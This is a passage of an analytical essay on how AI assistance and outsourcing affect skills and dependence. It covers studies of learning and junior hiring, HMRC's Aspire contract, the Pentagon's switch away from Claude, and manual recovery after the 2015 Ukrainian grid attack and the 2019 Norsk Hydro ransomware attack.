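New customer-support agents seem to have learned from AI. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 agents whose AI assistant suggested replies during live chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained most. Yao notes that during outages, agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, and those who had used it longer kept more of the gain.

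Other learners have benefited too. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a trial with 274 people in which maths help written by ChatGPT led to learning gains of 17 per cent, compared with under 2 per cent for people who got no help. According to Harvard (2024), physics students seemed to learn more with an AI tutor whose instructions their teachers had written for each lesson. Yao cites a study in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players.

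The results probably differ partly because of who did the thinking. Someone who plays chess against a computer still has to find their own moves. Tsipursky suggests that a support agent who edits a suggested reply and sees how the customer reacts gets useful feedback, while a student who copies a solution may skip the practice. The agents also ignored more than half of the suggestions, which means they were still judging them. No study has tested this explanation by randomly assigning people in the same job to different ways of using AI.

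The kind of skill probably matters too. A large part of customer support is phrasing things well, which workers can learn by reading good replies, but reading the answer to a maths problem teaches a student very little about how to solve the next one.

The studies also compared AI with different alternatives. In Turkey, students without AI spent the time practising, while in the trial of ChatGPT-written help, the comparison group got no help. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, points out that an AI tool can teach people more than no practice does but less than active practice would. An employer deciding whether to give juniors AI therefore needs to consider what they would do without it. If they would struggle with nobody to ask, AI may well be an improvement.

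The same tool can also help some juniors and hold back others. Yao describes a three-month randomised experiment in which Autor and colleagues gave AI to practising patent lawyers. The AI improved their drafts while they had it. In a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers did better than lawyers who had never had it. The juniors did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. The researchers interpret this as AI speeding up learning for some and replacing it for others.

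### Minutes, months and years

A low score a few minutes after using AI does not show a lasting loss. Someone who has just lost a convenient tool may be annoyed, or may not have adjusted yet. Trattner separates the effect of having the tool now from the effect of having practised with it earlier, and defines the second as the average of

Y(later, after practice c) − Y(later, after practice k)

where Y is performance on new problems, after a delay and without AI, and c and k are two ways of practising. The skilling effect that researchers proposed for doctors rests on a similar comparison. A negative value does not mean that anyone got worse. Both groups may have learned, one of them less than the other.

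Shen and Tamkin, Liu and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all tested people in the same session they had used AI, so none of them measured longer-term effects. The Turkish trial ran over a school term, but each exam came right after the practice. A month later, the programmers who had learned Trio without AI might have forgotten most of it too.

A few studies have followed people for longer. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which Barcaui found that undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework still did worse later. Trattner describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. Students who adopted AI got higher homework scores and lower closed-book exam scores, and later did worse in entrance examinations. This study did not randomly assign students to use AI, so the result depends on the assumption that early adopters would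 otherwise have progressed like the other students.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses nearly three years of data collected by a commercial learning platform after ChatGPT came out. It compares problems that AI could easily solve with ones it could not, and supervised students with unsupervised ones. It concludes that AI reduced both study time and how much students learned.

Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. The data do not show who used AI, so Yao looked for a pattern that suggested it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Ordinary users whose pattern was one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference equal to 6 per cent of the average gain. Users who had reached elite contests where organisers ban AI and supervise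 the contestants showed no significant loss. Among those who took up programming in the AI era and reached the main university contest, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with better team scores, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.055).

Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, screen out people who rely on it instead of practising, but not those who use it to practise. This is plausible, but solving problems at the first attempt can also be a sign of skill, and the shift in how people practised did not closely follow the release of any AI tool.

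Not every study finds harm. Trattner also cites an experiment on decision-making in which Karny and colleagues found neither a loss of skill nor any lasting benefit after people used AI. A meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), found that AI's effects on learning outcomes did not vary significantly with how long students used it. On balance, students who use AI mainly to get answers probably lose some lasting learning, but the size of the loss is very uncertain. There is much less evidence about juniors learning a profession at work.

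### Designs that keep the learner working

The guided tutor in Turkey shows that a school can avoid the loss with extra work from staff. Teachers had to write out the solutions and common mistakes for every problem. A teacher and another member of staff also supervised each class to stop students from opening other programs. At home, a student who tires of hints can ask an ordinary chatbot for the answer. This is why Liu and colleagues doubt that special teaching modes will help much by themselves.

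Schools can also use AI to choose what students practise. The Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight* describes a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei, where all the students had an AI tutor. For half of them, an algorithm chose the order of problems based on how they were doing. These students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the exam than those who worked from easy to hard. The trial compared two ways of using AI, so it does not show whether either was better than learning without AI. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that an AI mentor helped disadvantaged students manage their own learning when its rules prohibited it from giving answers.

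A simpler approach is to allow AI during practice and ban it in the assessment. Yao cites a 2026 committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that suggests allowing unrestricted use of AI on assignments in courses whose main assessment bans it. Students then have a reason to make sure they can do the work themselves.

Such an assessment needs supervision. In the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35 per cent of people in the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after clearer instructions. The assessment also needs to take place some time after the practice and use new problems. Schools and employers have a lot of data on assisted work, but it is a poor substitute for testing people without AI. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, says in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) that AI users are "basically borrowing skills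 from the AI". Wu and colleagues found that predictions based on people's performance with AI available overestimated how well AI users would later do alone.

### Fewer junior jobs

Even well-taught beginners will not become experts if nobody hires them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed monthly payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million US workers. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In less exposed occupations, it grew by about 10 per cent. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

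Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing young employees, and the decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from experience. If so, employers will want experienced people while hiring fewer of the beginners who could become experienced.

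AI may not have caused all of this. The gap shrinks when estimates adjust for the education that occupations require, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. The gap is also larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. A summary of the findings, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against one of the main alternative explanations.

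SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026).

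The evidence is therefore mixed on how much AI is to blame. It also gives only a rough idea of how many future experts there will be, because the occupations exposed to AI include customer service as well as software development.

### From a hiring freeze to a shortage

Suppose a software company has 100 senior reviewers and needs at least 80 (the numbers here are invented). Five leave every year. Juniors take eight years to become senior, and the company hires enough for five to qualify each year. It then stops hiring juniors because AI can do their work, and starts again only when it is about to run short of seniors.

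| Years since the company stopped hiring juniors | Future seniors in training | Senior reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 |
| 4 | 20 | 100 |
| 8 | 0 | 100 |
| 12 (hiring restarts) | 0 | 80 |
| 16 | 20 | 60 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 |

The company reaches its minimum after L + S/d years, where L is the training time, S is the number of seniors it can spare, and d is the number who leave each year. Here that is 8 + 20/5, or 12 years. For the first eight years the number of seniors does not change, and the company saves the juniors' salaries. When it starts hiring again, the first recruits take another eight years to qualify, and by then it has only 40 seniors. Five new seniors a year would only replace those who leave, so to recover, the company would have to train more juniors than before, with fewer people to teach them.

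A smaller cut would do much less damage. If the company hired 19 per cent fewer juniors, about four would qualify each year instead of five. The number of seniors would start to fall after eight years, but only by about one a year, so the company would take nearly 30 years to reach its minimum.

A company could also recruit seniors from its competitors, but not if they had all stopped training juniors too. AI might shorten the training, or become good enough at checking code that the company needs far fewer reviewers. Given how fast AI is improving, this could easily happen within 12 years. A company that stops hiring juniors is betting that it will. If it is wrong, it can't quickly make up the missing years of experience at any price. But the number of juniors in training starts to fall in the first year, so a company or profession that tracks it would have about 11 years' warning.

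## Outsourced government IT and the cost of bringing it back

A software company short of senior reviewers could pay a supplier to check its code, but it would then depend on the supplier's experts instead of its own. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, relied on outside experts for most of its computer systems for more than a decade. It later tried to take some of the work back, and Parliament's auditors recorded the difficulties it had.

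### What HMRC handed over

In 2004 the Inland Revenue, which soon became part of HMRC, signed a ten-year contract called Aspire with the technology company Capgemini. Capgemini and its main subcontractors, Fujitsu and Accenture, ran most of the major tax systems and supplied desktop computers, printing, telephones, networks and data centres. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014), the tax authority wanted continuity, better performance and quick access to up-to-date skills and technology.

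The Inland Revenue had already outsourced its IT before the Aspire contract, which moved the work to a new supplier. The new contract was expected to cost £1.6 billion less than continuing the old one. A client that depends on one supplier can therefore sometimes switch to another, even when it could not easily do the work itself.

Aspire mostly worked. The average employee lost 2,736 working minutes to IT failures in 2007–08, but only 387 in 2013–14. HMRC's operating costs fell by 30 per cent between 2006–07 and 2013–14, and the auditors considered Aspire's projects and services central to such improvements. HMRC collected about £500 billion a year with few serious failures.

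### Why the bill more than doubled

The National Audit Office estimated that HMRC would have spent £10.4 billion on the Aspire contract by the time it ended in 2017, compared with the £4.1 billion HMRC assumed when it chose Capgemini's bid. Merging the Inland Revenue's systems with those of Customs and Excise added £1.0 billion, extra projects and services added £3.0 billion, and a three-year extension added £2.3 billion. These additions account for the whole difference, so the cost rose mainly because HMRC bought much more than it had planned.

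HMRC may still have paid too much. It did not put any significant part of the contract out to competition after 2004, although comparisons with market prices had shown it was paying above the going rate. Capgemini and Fujitsu made more than twice the profit HMRC's original model had assumed. Their margins averaged 16 per cent, which HMRC believed was comparable with the rest of the industry. In *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2014), Margaret Hodge, chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, complained that HMRC had spent £5 billion without checking whether anyone else could offer a better deal.

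HMRC gave several reasons for not inviting other bids, including technical constraints, the need to respond quickly to new laws, and restrictions in the contract. The National Audit Office's *Replacing the Aspire contract* (2016) shows that HMRC had accepted some of those restrictions in return for savings.

| Renegotiation | What HMRC gained | What HMRC conceded |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Savings | Three more years of Aspire, and its right to withdraw services |
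| 2009 | Savings | Exclusive rights for the suppliers, a minimum level of spending, part of its share in high profits, and its option to compare prices until 2011 |
| 2011–12 | Savings, and a limited right to withdraw services and invite other bids | More of its share in high profits, while Fujitsu kept its exclusive rights |

These deals helped HMRC meet its budgets but weakened its position in later negotiations. The 2009 deal was especially risky because HMRC gave up price comparisons, its best evidence of whether it was overpaying, for two years.

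### From many bidders to one supplier

A client can become dependent even on a supplier it chose in a fair competition. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation".

Suppose a city council asks for bids to run its benefit payments, and five companies reply. None can charge much more than the work costs, because the council would choose a cheaper bid. The winner then writes programs to fit the council's rules, and the council rearranges its forms and offices around those programs. Both sides' investments are worth little outside this relationship, a property Williamson calls asset specificity.

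Knowledge also moves from the council to the supplier. Some of the council's technicians join the supplier, and others retire or change jobs. The supplier's staff repair faults every week, so they learn why a payment run fails after a bank holiday and which old program must never be restarted on a Friday, but they don't write most of it down. When the contract comes up for renewal, the other four companies can bid again, but they would have to pay to learn what the current supplier already knows. This makes switching expensive for the council, so it can no longer choose among the five companies as freely as it once did.

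The supplier also depends on the council. Its programs and its staff's knowledge would lose much of their value if the council left, so it has a reason not to demand too much. Clients can also protect themselves in the contract, with rights to compare prices, share in unusually high profits, or withdraw services. Williamson expected people to write such safeguards when they saw the danger, and HMRC's original contract included several. The theory explains less well why HMRC traded them away. The auditors attribute that decision to pressure to find savings.

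### How much a supplier can overcharge

The cost of leaving sets a limit on what the supplier can charge. Suppose the council would have to spend £250 million once to bring the work back, looks ten years ahead, and discounts future money at 5 per cent a year. An overcharge of £1 million a year, paid at the end of each year, costs the council

(1 − 1.05⁻¹⁰) / 0.05 ≈ £7.72 million

in today's money. Leaving pays only if the annual overcharge is more than 250 / 7.72, or about £32 million. If returning costs £100 million, the limit is about £13 million.

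| Cost of returning | How far ahead the council looks | When savings begin | Largest overcharge before leaving pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| £250 million | 10 years | First year | £32 million a year |
| £100 million | 10 years | First year | £13 million a year |
| £250 million | 10 years | Third year | £43 million a year |
| £250 million | 3 years | First year | £92 million a year |

A slow return in-house raises the limit, because the council pays for the move while it is still paying the supplier. A short planning horizon raises it much more, because a finance director who has to balance the next three budgets may reject a move that would easily pay for itself over ten years.

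The same calculation can be used to value skills that the council may never use. If keeping some technicians and up-to-date documentation reduces the cost of returning from £250 million to £100 million, the limit on what the supplier can charge falls by about £19 million a year. The council could justify spending up to that much a year on them, provided the supplier would otherwise charge as much as it could. A supplier may charge less to protect its reputation, or because another company could take over more cheaply than the council could. Even if the technicians are worth the money, anyone who judges them only by the work they do will probably see them as waste.

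This assumes that the council can tell how much it is being overcharged. Suppose the supplier asks for £5 million to change how the programs treat a new benefit. An experienced technician might know that the job takes six people three months. Once the last technician with that knowledge has left, the council can only ask the supplier whether the price is fair. If the council notices only half of any overcharge, the supplier can overcharge it by about £65 million a year before leaving appears worthwhile.

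The National Audit Office concluded that HMRC was "overly dependent on the technical capability" of its suppliers between 2004 and 2012, and that this limited its ability to manage the Aspire contract commercially. HMRC had left the suppliers responsible for the overall design of its systems and for how the parts worked together. The Inland Revenue, one of HMRC's predecessors, had probably lost some of this expertise before Aspire, since it had already outsourced its IT.

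In over 80 per cent of projects, HMRC and Capgemini changed the scope, schedule or budget after agreeing to it. Some changes reduced risk, but the auditors thought there were unusually many and that this made it very difficult to hold the suppliers to account. A client with few engineers of its own can't easily tell whether a change is sensible or just an excuse for a delay.

### Leaving Aspire

The British government turned against long contracts with a single main supplier in 2010, and HMRC accepted from 2011 that Aspire needed to change. In January 2012 HMRC and Capgemini agreed in principle that HMRC would manage Fujitsu and Accenture directly, partly so that it could learn what they did before inviting other companies to compete. HMRC took three years to do this, and finished only after promising a parliamentary committee that it would.

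By July 2014, three years before Aspire was due to end, HMRC had no business case for replacing it and had not worked out which skills it lacked. It had held competitions for only 14 contracts outside Aspire since 2012, with a combined annual value of about 3 per cent of Aspire's cost. The Public Accounts Committee wrote in *Managing and replacing the Aspire contract* (2015) that HMRC appeared "overly complacent".

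HMRC first planned to leave Aspire completely by June 2017 and take on up to 3,100 of the suppliers' staff. In February 2015 another government department said it would extend its own IT contract. Capgemini argued that government policy had changed, and asked for extensions to some Aspire services in return for handing over others early. Ministers also wanted HMRC to consider other options, and its commitments to save money and collect more tax depended on keeping the existing systems running.

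Under the final plan for the services that Capgemini and Fujitsu provided, HMRC would bring eight in-house, find new suppliers for five by 2017, and leave five with the existing suppliers until 2020. HMRC estimated that this plan was worth 30 to 60 per cent less than its earlier plan to bring more work in-house, but preferred it because it was less risky. HMRC had the authority to end the contract, but it needed the suppliers' cooperation to do so safely, and they could charge for that.

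HMRC also needed the suppliers' staff, because few others knew the old systems. In December 2015, 228 supplier staff and contractors moved to a company that HMRC had set up to employ them. HMRC worried that competitors would hire them away, and a separate company let it offer them suitable pay without setting a precedent for the civil service. An earlier transfer of 20 Capgemini staff, on a service outside Aspire, had helped HMRC plan the move.

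By April 2016 HMRC had assessed the skills of 1,061 of its IT staff, about two-thirds of the total. On average, they were not yet competent in a quarter of the skills their jobs required. HMRC also expected to need about 240 people to manage the replacement during the rest of 2016, around 100 of them from the private sector.

In 2016, HMRC expected to spend up to £700 million on the exit and to save about £200 million a year by 2020–21. About a quarter of the estimated cost was an allowance for over-optimism. HMRC expected three-quarters of the saving to come from removing or reducing the suppliers' profit margins and overheads.

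An exit that costs £700 million pays for itself, by the council's arithmetic, if it saves more than about £91 million a year. HMRC expected to save more than twice that, so money alone doesn't explain why it stayed so long. It had given up its right to withdraw services, would have had to compensate the suppliers for ending the contract early, and didn't have enough skilled people to take over.

HMRC never had to collect taxes without its suppliers, so the case doesn't show how long it could have done so. But it could have discovered much of its weakness sooner by assessing its staff's skills in 2004 instead of 2016, and by estimating the cost of leaving the contract before each renegotiation. Taking back one small service every few years would have been a better test, because it would have shown how long the transfer took and whether HMRC's own staff could do the work.

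### Governments often bring work back

Outsourcing does not always lead to lock-in. In *Privatization and Its Reverse* (2004) and later work, Amir Hefetz and Mildred Warner linked successive surveys of US local governments to see which services changed hands. Between 1992 and 1997, governments newly contracted out about 18 per cent of services and brought about 11 per cent back in-house. Between 1997 and 2002, they newly contracted out about 12 per cent and brought back about 18 per cent.

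The managers' most common reasons were poor quality and savings that had not materialised. In *Re-municipalization of public services: trend or hype?* (2021), Judith Clifton, Mildred Warner and colleagues similarly found from international research that governments mostly bring services back for practical reasons, as part of ordinary management, and less often as part of a political movement against privatisation.

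These studies are good evidence that governments can bring outsourced services back in-house, but weaker evidence that they can do so with computer systems. Many of the services local governments outsource, such as rubbish collection and park maintenance, use standard equipment that they can buy and workers they can hire who already know the job. Some of the apparent returns may also be survey errors, because different officials may have answered in different years.

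Governments can take a service back more easily if they never outsource all of it. Warner and Hefetz found that many US cities provide part of a service themselves and contract out the rest. A city that collects rubbish in half its districts still has lorries, supervisors and a good idea of what the work should cost, so it can judge the contractor's price and expand its own service if the contractor fails. HMRC had much less to build on, because 84 per cent of its technology spending went through Aspire.

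### Chinese models in American products

Companies may depend on AI suppliers in a similar way. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee warned that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt, were spreading in American businesses. The committees' Republican chairs compared these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

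In their warning, the chairs forecast only that replacing AI models that companies have adapted and built into other products "can take months of work". *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions, but the chairs used those terms for the general pattern, with Huawei and ZTE as the examples.

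They argue more convincingly that companies may not know which models they use. A developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product. A carrier can find a Huawei radio by inspecting its masts, but a hospital that buys a scheduling program may not know whose model it contains. Smalley lists an "AI bill of materials" among the committees' recommendations. Such a record would help a company identify what it would have to replace.

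Open weights also give customers a protection that Aspire did not, because a company can usually keep running the version it has downloaded if the developer raises its prices or closes. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company might then have to choose between keeping an ageing model and making a costly change, which is a milder form of lock-in than losing the system altogether.

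In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Agencies are now removing the Chinese company's technology, and how long this takes will depend partly on whether they can find it in their systems.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

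The US government has already tried to remove an American AI supplier. Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. Anthropic insisted on contract terms that restricted Claude's use for mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. On 3 March 2026 the defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the Pentagon and its contractors six months to phase out the company's products, according to Air Force Times (2026).

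The civilian departments of State, Treasury, and Health and Human Services said they had stopped using Anthropic's products within days of a White House order, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*.

The Pentagon found Claude harder to replace. Fortune (2026) reported that days after the ban, the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran, where AI was helping to identify potential targets. Palantir, a defence software company, would have to rebuild parts of Maven, a system for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, because it had built them with Anthropic's coding tool. A contractor told Air Force Times that certifying replacement systems could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. Others delayed the switch because they were still building automated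 processes with Claude or expected the dispute to end.

They had some reason to expect that. On 27 August a judge struck down the government's wider measures against Anthropic, though the Pentagon remained free to stop using Claude (*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, Popular AI, 2026). A month later an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own blacklisting, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026).

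Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, estimated that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work from Anthropic's models to others by 10 September. Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 11 October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

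The change therefore took about seven months, slightly longer than the deadline allowed but far less time than the contractor had predicted or HMRC had needed. Michael and Sankar both had reasons to present it as a success. Sankar's claim also fits poorly with March reports that staff had gone back to spreadsheets, although any disruption may have been brief. Still, if lock-in had been as strong as some users feared, the Pentagon could hardly have moved most of its classified work in six months.

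### Changing the model and keeping the habits

The Pentagon could leave Claude faster than HMRC could leave Capgemini largely because several other companies sold a similar product, while HMRC's old tax programs had no ready-made substitutes. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, installing a different model takes minutes. Claude also sat on top of existing software, so the Pentagon did not have to replace everything beneath it.

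The slower parts were security approvals, rebuilding the software around the model, and retraining people. Users had learned from months of trial and error which requests Claude handled badly and which answers needed checking. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, told Scientific American that people might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. An organisation that changes models may therefore be worse at judging the output for a while, even if the new model is better.

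Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. The Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and others. Having several suppliers should keep prices down. If the council in the earlier example could change AI suppliers for £10 million, its supplier could overcharge it by only about £1.3 million a year before the council would save money by switching.

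But having several suppliers does not make it easier to work without AI. Except for the tasks that went back to spreadsheets, the Pentagon replaced one AI model with others. Sankar told CBS that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Fifty people working eight-hour days for two weeks put in about 4,000 hours, so if Sankar is right, planning on that scale without AI would take about a thousand times as much labour. Sankar sells the software and may be exaggerating, but even a hundredfold difference would make a quick return to manual planning very difficult.

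HMRC could recover some of its lost knowledge by hiring the people who had been doing the work. An organisation that gives the work to an AI model can't do this, because the supplier's engineers know how to build the model but have never done the customer's job. The Pentagon would have to keep its experienced planners in practice, or train new ones while somebody still knew how to teach them.

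## Plants and power grids forced back to manual operation

When attackers disabled the computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies in 2015 and the Norwegian aluminium maker Norsk Hydro in 2019, the companies had nothing to switch to, unlike the Pentagon, which had other AI models when it dropped Claude. Their staff had to work by hand, and they mostly managed. Some of Norsk Hydro's plants did much worse than others, and comparing them helps show what the successful plants had kept.

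### Closing the breakers by hand

Electricity companies send power to homes through substations, where circuit breakers connect and disconnect the lines. Some Ukrainian companies had automated many of their substations, so an operator could open or close a breaker from a screen without sending anyone out. On 23 December 2015 attackers took over these controls and cut off power to about 225,000 customers, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a US government report based on interviews with the companies' staff.

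*Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017) describes how the operators could see breakers opening on their screens but could not stop it. The attack affected more than 50 substations. The operators eventually shut down their remote-control systems and sent technicians to the substations, where they switched the equipment to manual and closed the breakers themselves. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reported that power was back everywhere within three to six hours. In the Kyiv region, 80,000 customers had electricity again before seven that evening, about three and a half hours after the attack began.

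This worked partly because the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times, according to E&E News, and the crews knew where to drive and which breakers to look for. Lee and Conway, who helped investigate the attack, explain in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that the operators already knew what to do when lightning or a broken part disabled equipment. Unlike the operators Bainbridge described, they had regular practice because their grid was unreliable. The control system was also fairly new. Brink News' *Utilities Cybersecurity* says Ukraine was lucky to still have the knowledge and staff to return to manual operation, and that companies that have relied on modern control systems for longer would probably cope less well.

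A local grid is also easier to run by hand than an aircraft. Once a technician closes a breaker, current flows until something opens it, so nobody has to make constant corrections. A company can therefore lose remote control without losing power, which SANS says has happened many times.

Closing 50 breakers in one evening does take a lot of people, though. If N substations need a visit, each visit takes t hours including the drive, and the company has c crews, the job takes about

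T = N × t / c

hours. With 50 substations and one hour per visit (the hour is invented), nine crews finish in under six hours. Three crews would need almost 17. A company that has automated its substations has an obvious reason to cut its crews from nine to three, because on a normal day most of them have nothing to switch. The saving shows up in every annual budget, and the extra 11 hours only in a blackout.

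### Almost a year without automation

The companies restored power in six hours but went without their automation for almost a year. Lee and Conway think it is a misunderstanding to cite the six hours as proof of a successful defence, as people often do. Two months after the attack, CISA described all three companies as still running "under constrained operations". After more than four months, according to the trade publication Control Global, staff were still operating the grid manually, even though no major equipment was damaged. Brink News reports that the company serving the Kyiv region had to throw away its new control system and start again.

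During that time customers had electricity, but the companies had less protection against the next fault. An operator without remote control learns about a problem later and has to send someone to fix it. The companies had shown that they could do without the system for months, but this took more labour and carried more risk, and none of these reports quantifies either.

The outage was also small. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates its effect on the national power system as low, because the outage reached a very small share of Ukraine's consumers and lasted only hours. Crews who can visit 50 substations in an evening might need days to visit 500.

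American specialists disagreed about whether to copy the Ukrainians. Tom Fanning, then head of the utility Southern Company, told a conference that the industry could run the grid manually because "We used to do it." This is weak evidence, since the people who did it may have retired. Marty Edwards, who led the US government's response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a company with staff in one small region than for one spread over several states. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, called it "a step backward" to pursue manual operation at the expense of better digital defences. He has a point, because money spent on manual operation can't also be spent on defences, but a company still needs a way to keep running if its defences fail.

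### Norsk Hydro's good and bad weeks

Norsk Hydro is an aluminium company whose work ranges from mining bauxite, the metal's ore, to making window frames. Early on 19 March 2019, ransomware (software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for the key) disabled 500 of its servers and 2,700 of its PCs, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*. The company refused to pay and shut down its whole network. Some 35,000 employees in 40 countries came to work to find signs telling them not to turn on their computers.

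On 21 March Norsk Hydro reported that its energy and bauxite divisions were running as normal. Its smelters were too, though with more manual work than usual, and so were its rolling mills, with a few exceptions. The main disruption was in Extruded Solutions, the division that makes shaped aluminium parts to order. Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019) and *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019) describe that division's recovery. By 5 April the company was calling it close to normal, but with "a lot of workarounds".

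| Date in 2019 | Output of the three other units in Extruded Solutions | Output of its Building Systems unit |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | about 50% (whole division) | included in the 50% |
| 26 March | 70–80% | almost at a standstill |
| 28 March | 80–85% | 40–50% |
| 5 April | about 90% | about 75% |

Norsk Hydro's *Cyber attack* puts the total cost at around 800 million kroner, or roughly $90 million at the time. Of that, 300 to 350 million fell in the first quarter, according to Norsk Hydro's *First quarter 2019 results down on volumes prices and raw material costs* (2019). More than half of the cost therefore came after March, when even the worst-hit division was getting back to normal output, so production alone was a poor measure of how much disruption remained.

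### Knowing how, and knowing what to make

A smelter makes much the same metal every day, so its staff can keep working without knowing what each customer wants. An extrusion plant pushes hot aluminium through a shaped steel plate, called a die, and Norsk Hydro has more than 50,000 dies. Software tracked the orders and showed employees which die to use. BusinessLIVE's *Norsk Hydro cyberattack highlights the crucial role of technology* (2019) reports that the finance chief, Eivind Kallevik, said the critical problem was finding each customer's order and the recipe for fulfilling it. Another extruder told Argus Media that Norsk Hydro couldn't ship even finished metal without the order numbers and delivery addresses.

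The plant at Cressona, Pennsylvania, had the worst damage. Its technicians could still operate the presses, but they didn't know what to make. Employees telephoned customers and asked them to resend their orders by text message or to personal email accounts. The plant manager took old computers out of storage, bought up the local supply of printers, and had the sales staff put on safety gear and carry paper orders to the factory floor.

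The attack hardly affected the plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium. Its sales manager distrusted the IT system and printed all the orders every Monday morning, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, which draws on interviews with two of the company's executives. At other plants, people searched wastepaper baskets for printouts of customer details. The company's hydropower stations also escaped, because Norwegian rules require their systems to be separate from the rest of its IT.

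Much of what Norsk Hydro lacked was therefore information rather than skill. Studies of deskilling rarely measure this kind of loss. A company could test its press operators without the software, find them all excellent, and still be unable to fill an order for lack of information. The Finnish accountants, by contrast, had their old client files but had to relearn how to calculate the figures.

### The pensioners

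Some plants did lack workers with manual skills, and Norsk Hydro is one of the clearest industrial examples of never-skilling. Halvor Molland, its head of communication, told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that the company had automated some machines so thoroughly that "nobody in the workforce had experience of running them manually". Retired employees came back and offered to help.

It's less clear how much the pensioners mattered. Newspapers wrote that they had saved the company, but Molland would not go that far. Briggs (2019) describes them as people who knew the old paper system. The article, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, was published by Microsoft, which helped with the recovery. According to BloombergQuint, the pensioners printed and sorted orders at Magnor, near the Swedish border. They probably did different jobs at different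 plants, and none of these accounts includes their number or an estimate of how much output depended on them.

A company can't rely on help from retired staff for long. Someone who last ran a press by hand at 50 will be 70 two decades after the plant automates it. Norsk Hydro had not arranged for retirees to be available, and nobody would have noticed that fewer of them could help, because no count of the workforce includes retired staff.

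Even people who remember how to do the work by hand need manual controls to do it. Molland said that the company had gone too far with automation in some factories and removed "a few too many buttons", and that it had learned to put some manual controls back. Missing controls are far easier to find in advance than missing skills, because an engineer can walk through a plant and list the machines that nobody could start without the computer.

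### Who could decide, and who had time

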